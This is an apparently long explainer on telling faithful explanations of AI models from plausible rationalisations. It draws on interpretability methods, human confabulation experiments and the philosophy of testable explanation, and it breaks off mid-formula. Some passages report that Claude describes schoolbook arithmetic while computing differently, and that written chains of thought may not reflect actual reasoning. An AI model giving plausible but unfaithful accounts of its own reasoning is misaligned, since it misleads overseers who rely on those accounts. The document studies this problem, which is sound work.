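# Testable explanations of AI models and post-hoc rationalisation

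## What separates an explanation of a model from a rationalisation?

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model produced a particular output, or of how it produces outputs of a certain kind. Researchers call the study of such accounts interpretability or explainability. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies already use explanations of models in assessing loans and insurance risks. An account is a rationalisation if it justifies the output in sensible terms without reporting what determined it, and a reader may not notice this failure.

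The models are neural networks. A network takes numbers as input, such as the pixel values of a photograph or codes for pieces of text, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. In symbols, a layer turns a list of numbers $x$ into a new list $h = f(Wx + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ hold the weights and $f$ is the simple rule. The numbers in $h$ are called activations. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. During training, an algorithm goes through a very large number of examples and adjusts each weight slightly to make the outputs less wrong.

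Anyone who holds a model's weights can print out every step of its calculation, but this doesn't settle why an output occurred. The same weights produce all of the model's outputs, so they don't single out what mattered for this one, and following one input through the network yields an enormous list of unlabelled multiplications. A language model performs billions of computations for each word it writes. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, the strategies in those computations "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Examining single neurons, the units whose values make up the activations, is of limited help. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) points out that one neuron typically performs many seemingly unrelated functions, perhaps because a network represents more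 concepts than it has neurons.

Checking a model's answers doesn't show how it reached them either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites an image classifier whose accuracy score didn't show that it recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures in its data carried a copyright tag.

### Three ways of explaining a network

The first way is feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its importance to the output. A common method takes the derivative of the output $y$ with respect to each input number, $\partial y / \partial x_i$. If a tiny change in $x_i$ changes $y$ a lot, $x_i$ counts as important. The scores can be shown as a heatmap over a photograph, also called a saliency map, or as highlighted words in a text. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applications. If the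 method marks "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" as important for the recommendation, that is a reason to check the model for gender bias.

Other researchers try to describe the mechanism inside the model. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Their tracing suggested two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They then intervened, deliberately changing the activations. When they suppressed the components for Texas and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Examples like this are selected successes, and the researchers estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

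Single neurons mix unrelated concepts, so researchers use other tools to find components like the one "for Texas". One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations from a few active items in a very long learned list. Researchers hope that each item stands for one concept, but Šekrst and Geld stress that the training doesn't reward readable items. A person or another model then names each item based on the inputs that activate it most strongly. Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of this tool, with 30 million items.

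The third kind of explanation consists of words. A user can ask a language model for its reasons after it has answered. Many models also write a chain of thought, a step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Natural language autoencoders pair two models, one that turns an activation into English and another that rebuilds the activation from the English. People can read explanations in words without training, which is most of their appeal but also causes much of the difficulty with them.

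### Faithfulness and plausibility

When asked how it worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, Claude describes the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. Anthropic traced the computation and found a different method, in which one path in the network approximated the sum, a parallel path worked out the last digit exactly, and the two results combined into 95. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had no such guide when learning to do it.

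The two accounts of this sum illustrate a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out for the whole field. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that actually led to the model's output. The schoolbook account is plausible and unfaithful. The account with two parallel paths is the other way round: it looks strange to anyone who learned column addition, yet it is closer to what the network computes. (That is so if the tracing is right, and the tracing studies the model through a more readable stand-in that copies it imperfectly.)

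People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation. A survey that asks users whether an explanation looks right therefore measures only plausibility. So does a comparison with the reasons human experts would have given, because a model can be right for reasons no expert would use, and wrong outputs need explaining too.

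Even an explanation that demonstrably helps its users may contain no information about how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon notice that highlighted words go with correct answers, and they make better decisions. But they learn nothing about how the model reached those answers, because the highlights were chosen at random in both cases.

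They worry about people who act on an explanation without knowing that a plausible explanation can be unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give the judge, who would at least ignore an obviously bad one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

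Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves things out, and for some inputs it will not match that computation. Jacovi and Goldberg expect practically every method to fail if faithfulness is judged as a strict yes or no. They suggest researchers ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

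### A refused loan

In a hypothetical example of this distinction, a bank's model refuses every applicant from certain postcodes and approves everyone else. One refused applicant, who earns £24,000 a year, receives the explanation "income too low".

The sentence is too vague to be proved wrong. If the applicant came back with an income of £45,000 and the model refused again, the bank could say that £45,000 is still too low. The bank could instead say that the model refused only because the income was under £30,000. That explanation implies how the model should treat altered copies of the application, known as counterfactual inputs.

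| Change to the application | "Income under £30,000" predicts | The postcode model returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refusal | Refusal |
| Income rises to £45,000, same postcode | Approval | Refusal |
| Same income, postcode changes to an approved area | Refusal | Approval |
| Both change | Approval | Approval |

The first and last rows can't test the explanation, because the true and false accounts predict the same decision there. Only the second row matters to the applicant. If the refusal stands when income rises and the postcode stays fixed, the explanation is false.

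Strictly, the false claim is that low income was the whole reason. Suppose the model had required both an approved postcode and an income of £30,000. Raising the income alone would again have changed nothing, even though income played a part. The explanation would then have been half right, and a more faithful one would have named both conditions. This is one way faithfulness can be a matter of degree, and it is why we usually need a second experiment (here, the third row) after a failed prediction to learn what should replace the explanation.

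The bank could have honestly believed its own explanation. Incomes cluster by area, so 90 of every 100 people whom the model refuses might earn less than £30,000. An auditor who checks the old files would then find that the explanation fits 90% of refusals, and might well approve it. The other ten applicants were refused despite earning more, which is evidence against the explanation, but they are easy to dismiss as exceptions. Changing one detail of an application at a time removes the ambiguity. Philosophers have written separately about whether an explanation *must* predict the effects of such changes to deserve belief.

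### Two senses of "post-hoc"

Suppose that a second program wrote the bank's sentence, after training on thousands of notes in which human loan officers gave their reasons. Loan officers often write "income too low", so the program does too. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss this design, a text generator that learns from human explanations, and observe that it favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness.

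People call such explanations "post-hoc", a term with two meanings. In the technical sense, which Madsen and colleagues use, a post-hoc explanation is one computed after the model has been trained, whereas an intrinsic explanation comes from a model designed to be readable. Explaining something afterwards is not a fault in itself, since air-crash investigators do the same, using the wreckage as evidence. A gradient heatmap is post-hoc in this technical sense, but its scores are computed from the network's own weights, so it has at least some connection to the network.

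The other sense is a criticism, meaning that nothing about what happened constrained the account. The bank's text generator receives only an application and a refusal, so it would write "income too low" whether the network had relied on income, postcode or some other feature. At a second bank, whose model does rely on income, the generator would print the same sentence, and it would be true by luck. A customer of either bank has no way of knowing whether the sentence is true.

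An explanation can also be unconstrained when it comes before the answer. A chain of thought isn't post-hoc in the everyday sense, but as Šekrst and Geld argue, an evaluation that checks only the final answer doesn't require the text before it to be accurate. It takes experiments to find out how often language models' written reasoning is inaccurate in this way.

The useful test of any account is whether it would have been different if the cause had been different. Psychologists applied this test to people's accounts long before anyone applied it to software.

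### Reasons people give for their own choices

In a shop, Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, invited 52 passers-by to say which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by a factor of almost four to one, and when the interviewers asked why, not one person mentioned its position. Asked outright whether position could have played a part, virtually all of them denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. (The finding was an accident. The experimenters had been trying, without success, to influence people through the smell of the garments.)

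In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Some pairs were meant to prime an answer. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of primed answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide is the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

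Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, without consulting any memory of the process. Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea in an experiment, described in the same article, that compared participants with observers. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. The experimenters varied five details, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her and then estimated how much each detail had swayed them. Observers who had never seen the file guessed how such details would sway a person.

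For ratings of intelligence, the participants' reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, but the observers' guesses correlated at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' figures were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers were about as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. By that standard, a correct explanation from the second bank's text generator is not evidence of self-awareness.

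This work has had critics from the start, and the researchers raised some of the objections themselves. Participants may have denied a silly-sounding influence to avoid looking foolish. The hidden influence may also have been only one of several causes, with the reason a person gave being another. Smith and Miller objected in 1978, as Šekrst and Geld recount, that effects measured across groups cannot establish what any single participant had access to, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant data found clear signs of some access. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) has argued that the usual reading of the stocking study has the wrong target, because introspection is directed at the process of deciding and not at the psychological causes of that process. This argument may well rescue introspection, but it does little to support the stated reasons as explanations, because an explanation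 of a choice or an output has to identify the cause correctly.

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment that largely answers the complaint about groups and individuals. The experimenters showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of the 354 such trials (13%). Including swaps they reported only in interviews afterwards, the total was at most 26%. Participants did not detect more swaps when the two faces were less alike.

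The rest explained a choice they had not made. Some cited a feature that only the swapped-in face had, so it could not have been the reason for their original choice. Independent raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which faces had been swapped, and their scores showed no difference between explanations of swapped faces and explanations of genuine choices. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed such a swap.

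*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found the same effect with jam and tea, where shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. People don't invent all their reasons, though. A few of the participants who were holding the wrong photograph described the face they had originally picked. Later work that Šekrst and Geld discuss found that misleading feedback influenced people's reports more when their own evidence about the decision was weak, which suggests that the reports mix memory and guesswork. Still, for most of the reports in the face experiment, the only way to tell a reason from a rationalisation was to know which photograph the experimenter had handed over.

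## Why should an explanation have to make predictions?

In the experiment with swapped photographs, the experimenters could tell a real reason from an invented one because they had made the swap themselves. Nobody is in that position with a neural network. Training produced its weights, and there is no record of the true reasons for an output with which to compare an explanation. People have to judge the explanation by what follows from it, and the argument for doing so has three premises:

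1. People want explanations of a model in order to infer what the model would do in other cases.
2. An account that is compatible with every outcome supports no such inference.
3. That an account is convincing is not evidence that it is true.

If all three hold, we should believe an explanation only after it has been tested in a way that could have shown it to be wrong. It must predict results that might not appear, and someone must check whether they do. Philosophers developed most of this argument using examples such as eclipses and flagpoles, and it needs some changes before it applies to AI models.

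### What people want an explanation for

*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) uses the history of scurvy to show what an explanation adds to a well-tested fact. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind showed in a controlled trial that lemons cured the disease, and in 1797 the British navy introduced a daily ration for all sailors. For more than a century afterwards the remedy sometimes failed, because people had boiled the juice to preserve it, stored it in copper, or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Nobody could explain these failures until vitamin C was identified in 1933. Before then, a ship's surgeon could know that lemons cured scurvy and still be unable to predict whether boiled lime juice would.

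A bank whose model has a good record on past applicants is in much the same position as the navy. It needs an explanation of the model when the applicants change.

The first premise doesn't cover every request for an explanation. A company may want a document for its files or a sentence to calm an angry customer, and an explanation can serve either purpose without supporting any inference. But a refused applicant who asks what to change is asking about an application the model hasn't processed yet. Even someone who only asks "was it my postcode?" wants to know what the model would have done with a different one. The premise holds whenever someone intends to act on the explanation or hold the bank to it.

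### Accounts that fit whatever happens

In 1919 the philosopher Karl Popper worked in Vienna with Alfred Adler, a psychologist who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls telling Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit the theory. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

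Popper objected that Adler's theory could fit any outcome. He imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men suffered from feelings of inferiority, and the first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, while the second needed to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Knowing that a man feels inferior therefore doesn't help us predict which of the two he will do. If $A$ is the account and $O$ is any outcome, then $P(O \mid A) = P(O)$, so the account doesn't change the probability of anything. The bank's explanation, "income too low", has the same defect.

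Popper contrasts this with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so that stars near the sun should appear slightly displaced. Astronomers could check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse and comparing the picture with one taken at night. If they had found no shift, the theory would have been wrong, and no shift is what everybody before Einstein would have expected. (Popper admits in a footnote that he is simplifying, since an older theory of light can yield about half of the effect. The size of the shift therefore mattered as well as its existence.)

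Karl Popper concluded that you can easily find confirmations for nearly any theory if you look for them, and that they should count only when they come from a risky prediction. He also held that some theories are more testable than others, and that a theory is better the more it rules out.

The second premise is slightly too strong if read strictly. The claim "The model usually refuses applicants from this postcode" is compatible with any single decision, but it is still informative because it raises the probability we should assign to a refusal. An account is useless for inference only if it doesn't change the probability of any outcome. This distinction matters because many claims about language models describe tendencies.

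The premise also does not imply that an untestable account is false. Popper did not doubt that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, but their followers had no way to find out which things.

### Why conviction is poor evidence

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) borrows an example from the philosopher Edgar Zilsel. If we hear that a town's morale collapsed after months of bombing, we easily understand why. If we hear instead that the bombing produced a defiant spirit of resistance, we understand that just as easily. Both accounts are convincing, so we can't tell from the feeling of understanding which one is true.

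Hempel and Oppenheim also deny that an explanation has to reduce the strange to the familiar. The theory of relativity is less familiar than most of what it explains. Vitalist biologists explained living things by a "vital force", which sounds familiar but accounts for nothing. Nobody has seen a vital force or a gravitational field, but Hempel and Oppenheim argue that physicists have laws for how strong gravitational fields are and can test claims about them indirectly, whereas the vitalists had neither laws nor tests.

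The third premise also needs a qualification. If an experienced mechanic finds an account of a noisy gearbox convincing, that is some evidence for it, because she has tested and corrected her judgement over hundreds of repairs. People who read explanations of neural networks have rarely had that kind of training. If the explanation comes from a text generator that imitates human reasons, it will sound right whatever the network did. The exception therefore depends on earlier tests, and the third premise still holds where nobody has carried them out.

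### Is an explanation a prediction made late?

Hempel and Oppenheim had a stricter idea of what an explanation is. Put a mercury thermometer into hot water and the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside, and then the mercury warms and expands by more than the glass did. In their scheme such an explanation is a deduction:

$$C_1, \dots, C_k,\; L_1, \dots, L_r \;\vdash\; E$$

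The $C$s state particular conditions (there is a glass tube, and the water is hot), the $L$s are general laws (how mercury and glass expand), and $E$ describes the event. Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements. $E$ must follow logically from the premises, and the derivation must need at least one law. The premises must be testable by experiment or observation, at least in principle, and they must be true.

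A scientific prediction has the same form as an explanation. We call the deduction an explanation if $E$ has already happened when someone supplies the premises, and a prediction if $E$ hasn't happened yet. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that an explanation isn't fully adequate unless someone could have used it to predict $E$. By this standard, "the car overturned because a tyre blew out" is incomplete, because many cars with blown tyres stay upright.

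An explanation of a loan refusal fits the scheme easily. The condition is that the applicant earns £24,000, and the law is that the model refuses everyone who earns under £30,000. The refusal follows from these, and the same law applies to the next applicant.

Two well-known counterexamples show that deducing a fact from laws and true premises isn't enough to explain it. In the first, a flagpole of height $H$ on level ground casts a shadow of length $S = H/\tan A$ when the sun is at angle $A$. With the sun at 30°, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres, and the pole's height helps explain the shadow's length. But a surveyor can rearrange the equation as $H = S \tan A$ and use the same laws and true premises to deduce the pole's height from its shadow, even though the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall.

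Something can predict an event without explaining it. A falling barometer predicts storms quite reliably but doesn't explain them, because a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

These examples show that correct predictions are not enough, not that explanations can do without them. The auditor found that "income too low" matched 90% of the bank's refusals, but low income predicted refusal without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. Low income and refusal went together in the files because both were linked to postcode. An explanation of a model therefore has to predict more than the next case of the same kind.

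### What if things had been different?

The philosopher James Woodward has given the most useful account of which predictions matter. According to Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, an explanation answers a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. His main example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. A physicist adds up the contributions of many short pieces of wire and finds

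$$E = \frac{1}{2\pi\varepsilon_0}\,\frac{\lambda}{r}$$

where $\lambda$ is the charge per unit of length, $r$ is the distance from the wire and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. The formula gives the field that exists, and also the field that would exist with twice the charge or at half the distance. The same method gives the field for a wire bent into a circle. It also shows what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

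These questions have to be about interventions. If we observe a different barometer reading, we should expect different weather, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. For an intervention on $X$ to show whether $X$ affects $Y$, Woodward requires that the change in $X$ be due entirely to the intervention, that the intervention affect $Y$ only through $X$, if at all, and that it not be correlated with other causes of $Y$.

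The same reasoning applies to the flagpole. Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, points out that shortening the pole shortens its shadow, but cutting off the shadow with a screen doesn't change the pole's height. This difference is why the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse.

Woodward also drops the demand for strict laws. Instead, the generalisation in an explanation has to keep holding when someone intervenes on the conditions it mentions. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" fails this requirement even if it is true, because a penny put in my pocket doesn't become a dime. Hitchcock and Woodward add that an explanatory generalisation may have exceptions, as long as it holds under suitable interventions. This suits neural networks, whose behaviour follows few simple laws. An account of how a model handles loan applications needn't apply to any other model,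 or even to every application.

### Why the idea suits neural networks

Outside computing, interventions are hard to do well. A doctor can't treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated at the same time, so medical trials compare groups. Smith and Miller objected to the studies of human self-knowledge because of this limitation, since group effects don't show what happened in one person.

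An experimenter can run an input through a network, note the output, then run the same input again with a single activation changed. This comes close to satisfying Woodward's conditions by construction. The experimenter alone sets the new value. Everything computed earlier and the rest of that layer stay the same, so any effect on the output has to pass through the changed activation. She can also pick the inputs at random, which breaks any correlation with other causes. Few other sciences allow experiments this precise and repeatable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can intervene at any point to arbitrarily high precision, and that their experiments are perfectly reproducible.

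Concepts are harder to change than single numbers. An explanation that mentions "Texas" refers to a pattern across many activations, and overwriting that pattern may also change other things. The output may then change through a route the explanation doesn't mention, which violates Woodward's second condition. Some people, such as a bank's customers, can't change the activations at all, though an auditor with permission to submit altered applications can still intervene on the inputs.

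An explanation must also do more than answer what-if questions. Otherwise the best explanation of a network would be the network itself, since running it answers every such question without error, even though nobody would learn anything from that. Franklin-Hall (2016) raises a general form of this problem in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, arguing that early versions of the interventionist theory can show that high-level explanations are causally relevant, but not that they are ever better than fine-grained physical ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer part of an answer when they describe an explanation as a compression, a shorter description from which one can recover or predict the data. They add that the compression must help people understand, since a zip file is short but explains nothing. The predictions worth having are therefore those that a person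 can derive from the explanation without running the model.

### Sciences that explain the past

Evolutionary biologists can explain how a species got its traits without being able to predict which species will evolve next. In 1962, Michael Scriven used this example against Hempel and Oppenheim's account of explanation, and he was right that it doesn't fit.

Boge and Mosig adopt a weaker requirement from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An explanation has to make testable predictions available, which can be about the past, but it need not be a prediction itself. A biologist who explains why a beak is long can predict the diet of a related bird that nobody has examined.

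The weaker requirement still matters. In 1979 the biologists Gould and Lewontin complained that some of their colleagues assumed every trait was useful and could, with enough effort, always find a story about its use. Others have since successfully tested particular explanations of this kind, so it makes sense to test each explanation separately rather than reject or trust a whole style of explanation.

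The objection narrows the claim by changing what "prediction" means. The predicted result can be in the past, as long as nobody used it to construct the explanation. This concession makes little difference for AI models, because an auditor can invent a new application in a minute and run the model on it. It matters more after an incident, if the company has already retired the model or failed to keep the input.

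### Blaming something else for a failed test

A prediction never follows from one hypothesis alone. The astronomers who tested Einstein's theory also had to assume that their telescopes and photographic plates were reliable. When a prediction fails, we can infer that at least one of the assumptions behind it was wrong, but not which one. Philosophers associate this problem with the physicist Pierre Duhem and the logician W. V. Quine, and it casts doubt on the idea that a single result can refute an explanation.

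Suppose an auditor raises the applicant's income to £45,000 and the model refuses again. The bank could defend its explanation, "income under £30,000", by saying that the new figure didn't match the applicant's tax record and set off a fraud check. Popper says that one can always rescue a theory by adding an assumption, but that doing so lowers its scientific status. His answer is incomplete, because the added assumption is sometimes correct, and the bank may really have a fraud check.

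The auditor can test the bank's excuse by changing the tax record to match the income and submitting the application again. If the model still refuses, the bank will need another excuse, and each new excuse makes new predictions. Woodward accepts that we must assume some causal claims to test others, but he denies that this is a vicious circle, because we don't have to assume the claim we are testing.

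Boge and Mosig give up strict falsification for other reasons: the point at which a result counts as a refutation is arbitrary, and falsifiability itself is hard to define. But their replacement helps with auxiliary assumptions too. They set rival explanations in competition, using a measure of explanatory power that Schupbach and Sprenger proposed. Leaving out background knowledge, the power of a hypothesis $H$ to explain a test result $T$ is

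$$\mathcal{E}(T,H) = \frac{P(H \mid T) - P(H \mid \neg T)}{P(H \mid T) + P(H \mid \neg T)}$$

The measure runs from −1, when $H$ would explain the absence of the result, to 1, when $H$ explains the result perfectly. A good test produces a result that one hypothesis explains and its rival does not.

An auditor thinks the income and postcode accounts are equally likely, and allows a 2% chance that either account's prediction will fail because of a mishap in the test. She raises the income, keeps the postcode, and the model still refuses the application. Her probability for the postcode account rises from 50% to 98%. That account's explanatory power is (0.98 − 0.02)/(0.98 + 0.02) = 0.96, and the income account's is −0.96. If she had resubmitted the original application, both accounts would have predicted refusal and scored zero.

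Suppose she now thinks there is a 30% chance that the model would refuse the altered application even if the income account were true, because of the fraud check. Her probability for the postcode account then rises only to about 77%. Doubts about auxiliary assumptions therefore weaken a test, but she can recover most of the loss by looking for the fraud check directly. Given this objection, one failed prediction doesn't refute an explanation, but it counts against the explanation to the extent that a rival predicted the result better.

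### Useful falsehoods

William Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends the common technique of explaining a complicated model by fitting a much simpler one to its behaviour. Critics say that this yields only a rationale, because the simple model works differently from the original. Fleisher answers that scientific models also misrepresent their subjects and still give real understanding, as when physicists learn a great deal from imaginary frictionless planes.

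He is right that an explanation needn't be true in every detail. That removes Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that all the premises be true, but not their requirement that the premises be testable. The frictionless plane gives nearly correct results for a puck on ice and very inaccurate ones for a box on carpet, and physicists can use it because they know which cases it suits. An idealised account of a network also needs to specify where it applies. If a bank's model requires both an approved postcode and an income of £30,000, then "it decides on income" is false in general but exactly right for applicants from approved postcodes, and an auditor can test it on them.

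However, anyone who offers an explanation as an idealisation has to state its limits before it is tested. Calling it an idealisation only after it has failed rescues it from refutation in the way Popper described.

### Explanations for a purpose

Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the asker's interests determine what counts as a good answer. He tells a story about a tower whose owner chose its height so that its shadow would reach a certain terrace. A tower's height usually explains its shadow, but here the shadow seems to explain the height, so the direction of explanation appears to depend on context.

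The story is less damaging than it looks. The owner's wish for a long shadow came before the tower and determined its height. Hempel and Oppenheim had made this point about goals in general, arguing that a person's existing desire determines the action, not the future event the person desires. If the owner had wanted a shorter shadow, he would have built a lower tower, but blocking the shadow with a screen on the terrace would not have changed the tower's height.

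A deeper disagreement remains about where direction comes from. Woodward holds that reliable procedures can find it from facts about the world. *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, a reply to him, observes that pragmatists can accept all the statistical facts and still maintain that people supply the direction. We don't have to settle this disagreement to explain a network, because its designers built it so that earlier layers feed later ones, and both sides can read the order of computation from the program.

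Van Fraassen's view narrows the claim in another way, because purpose determines which question an explanation has to answer and how precisely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise argue that someone who wants to steer a network crudely can accept a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour. So there is no single test that every explanation must pass. But once the bank's customer has asked whether a higher income would have got her the loan, the answer depends on whether the model approves the altered application, not on her interests.

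### Two proposals for AI

Boge and Mosig argue that explanations built on the output of explainable AI should meet the same standard as scientific explanations, and so be testable. For an explanation to be testable, there must be definable circumstances in which one would reject it, and it must be precise enough for someone to state those circumstances. Boge and Mosig mainly want to use models to learn about the world, such as what causes a disease, so their cases mix questions about the model with questions about the world, which are better kept apart.

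Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise images of tumours and produced maps of the pixels that mattered most. The maps seemed to mark cancerous tissue, but they might have marked bright pixels. The researchers compared them with the same tissue after chemical staining, which shows where the tumour is, and the two agreed. The maps could have failed this test, but it checked them against the tissue, not the network. A network that relied on something that merely accompanies tumours could have produced a similar map. Testing whether the tumour regions determined the output would require altering them and running the network again.

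In another case, Feldmann and colleagues trained models to recognise drug molecules that act on two proteins at once, and the importance scores highlighted a fragment identical to caffeine. A literature search then found a separate class of caffeine derivatives that do act on two proteins. Boge and Mosig think this leaves only one reasonable explanation, which seems too generous. A search for derivatives that act on two proteins tends to find some, and chemists may never have reported the ones that act on one protein or none. Boge and Mosig also suggest a much stronger test, which is to change the fragment and see whether the molecule still acts on both proteins.

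Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, as the search for explanations with four properties. The explanations are model-level, meaning that they concern the network and not the surrounding software. They are ontic, meaning that they refer to things really present in the network and not to convenient fictions. They are also causal-mechanistic, meaning that they trace the steps from input to output without gaps, and falsifiable. The paper discusses the first three properties but gives no separate argument for falsifiability, so readers who want one must turn to the philosophers it draws on. Leavitt and Morcos had already called for falsifiable interpretability research in 2020, with advice on how to do it.

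The distinction they draw between two kinds of faithfulness is more important for testing. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's. In their notation, the values $s_i$ that the explanation assigns to each layer $i$ should be close to the model's actual activations $x_i$, for inputs of the relevant kind. This assumes that the network contains a definite explanation. A footnote refers to an argument that there is only one, but the cross-reference is broken.

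An explanation of how Claude adds 36 and 59 has to do more than match its answer. Claude could carry the 1, as taught in school, or use two parallel paths, one to estimate the size of the sum and the other to work out the last digit. Both methods give 95, and they agree on every other sum, so no list of additions could separate them. Interfering with the intermediate steps could separate them. If Claude carries the 1, blocking the carry should turn 95 into 85. If it uses two paths, disturbing the first should spoil the estimate but leave the final 5 in place.

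## What does a testable claim about a model look like?

Blocking the carry in a sum is a good test of the claim "Claude carries the 1" because the claim specifies a step and implies a particular wrong answer if someone removes that step. Many published claims about neural networks are much less specific. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, criticised the field for relying too heavily on intuition and set out how to turn an intuition into a claim that an experiment could refute.

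They begin with an example from statistics of how badly intuition can fail. If we draw single numbers from a bell curve, most of them fall near the middle. We might expect the same of points with 1,000 coordinates, each drawn from that curve, but almost none of these points lie near the centre. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, each squared coordinate averages 1, so the distance from the centre is

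$$\sqrt{x_1^2 + \dots + x_{1000}^2} \approx \sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$$

nearly every time. The points form a thin shell, like a soap bubble. A network's activations are also long lists of numbers, and a picture in two or three dimensions can mislead us about them in the same way.

Leavitt and Morcos name five obstacles to better research. The main one is the vague hypothesis, which doesn't specify what we would see if it were false. Another is the persuasive picture, because a striking image gives a feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. In an example they take from Huszár, a neuron responds to random static, but a program that searches for its "optimal" input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. Researchers also adopt methods without checking that these reflect anything the network uses, and several popular heatmap methods failed such checks.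 They often inspect a few images by eye instead of computing a number, which leaves them free to pick flattering examples, perhaps without noticing. Many also claim that an explanation helps people without testing this on people.

Intuition is still useful, and Leavitt and Morcos call it an indispensable first step. Even an unvalidated heatmap can be a useful source of hypotheses, as long as researchers test them by other means. Leavitt and Morcos also advise researchers to be more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels. Taken literally, this advice is too strong, because many true results feel obvious.

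### One hypothesis in four versions

Some neurons in image-recognition networks respond strongly to one feature, such as curves. Leavitt and Morcos rewrite a claim about these feature-selective neurons three times.

The "very weak" version is that feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how deep networks work. No experiment could refute this, because nobody has said what a network would be like if these neurons were not its foundation.

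The "weak" version predicts that if feature selectivity is important, we should find feature-selective neurons. This is falsifiable because we might find none, but the prediction is easy to meet. Some neurons in a large network will respond more to curves than to other things by chance, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how many would be more than chance. The neurons could also exist without affecting the output.

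The "average" version makes a causal claim by replacing "important" with "necessary" and specifying an intervention. If feature selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy on new images, then ablating single feature-selective neurons (setting their activations to zero) should lower that accuracy. As a real example of such work, Leavitt and Morcos cite Bau and colleagues, who found sets of units in an image generator that control whether windows or people appear in its pictures. But ablating almost any neuron might lower accuracy a little, so a drop alone wouldn't show that selectivity was the reason.

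The "strong" version therefore predicts where the damage will occur and how large it will be. Ablating curve neurons should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. This version also names a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves by a pattern spread across many neurons. If the rival is right, removing the pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons. We can write the pattern as a direction $v$ of length 1 and remove it from the activations $h$ by computing

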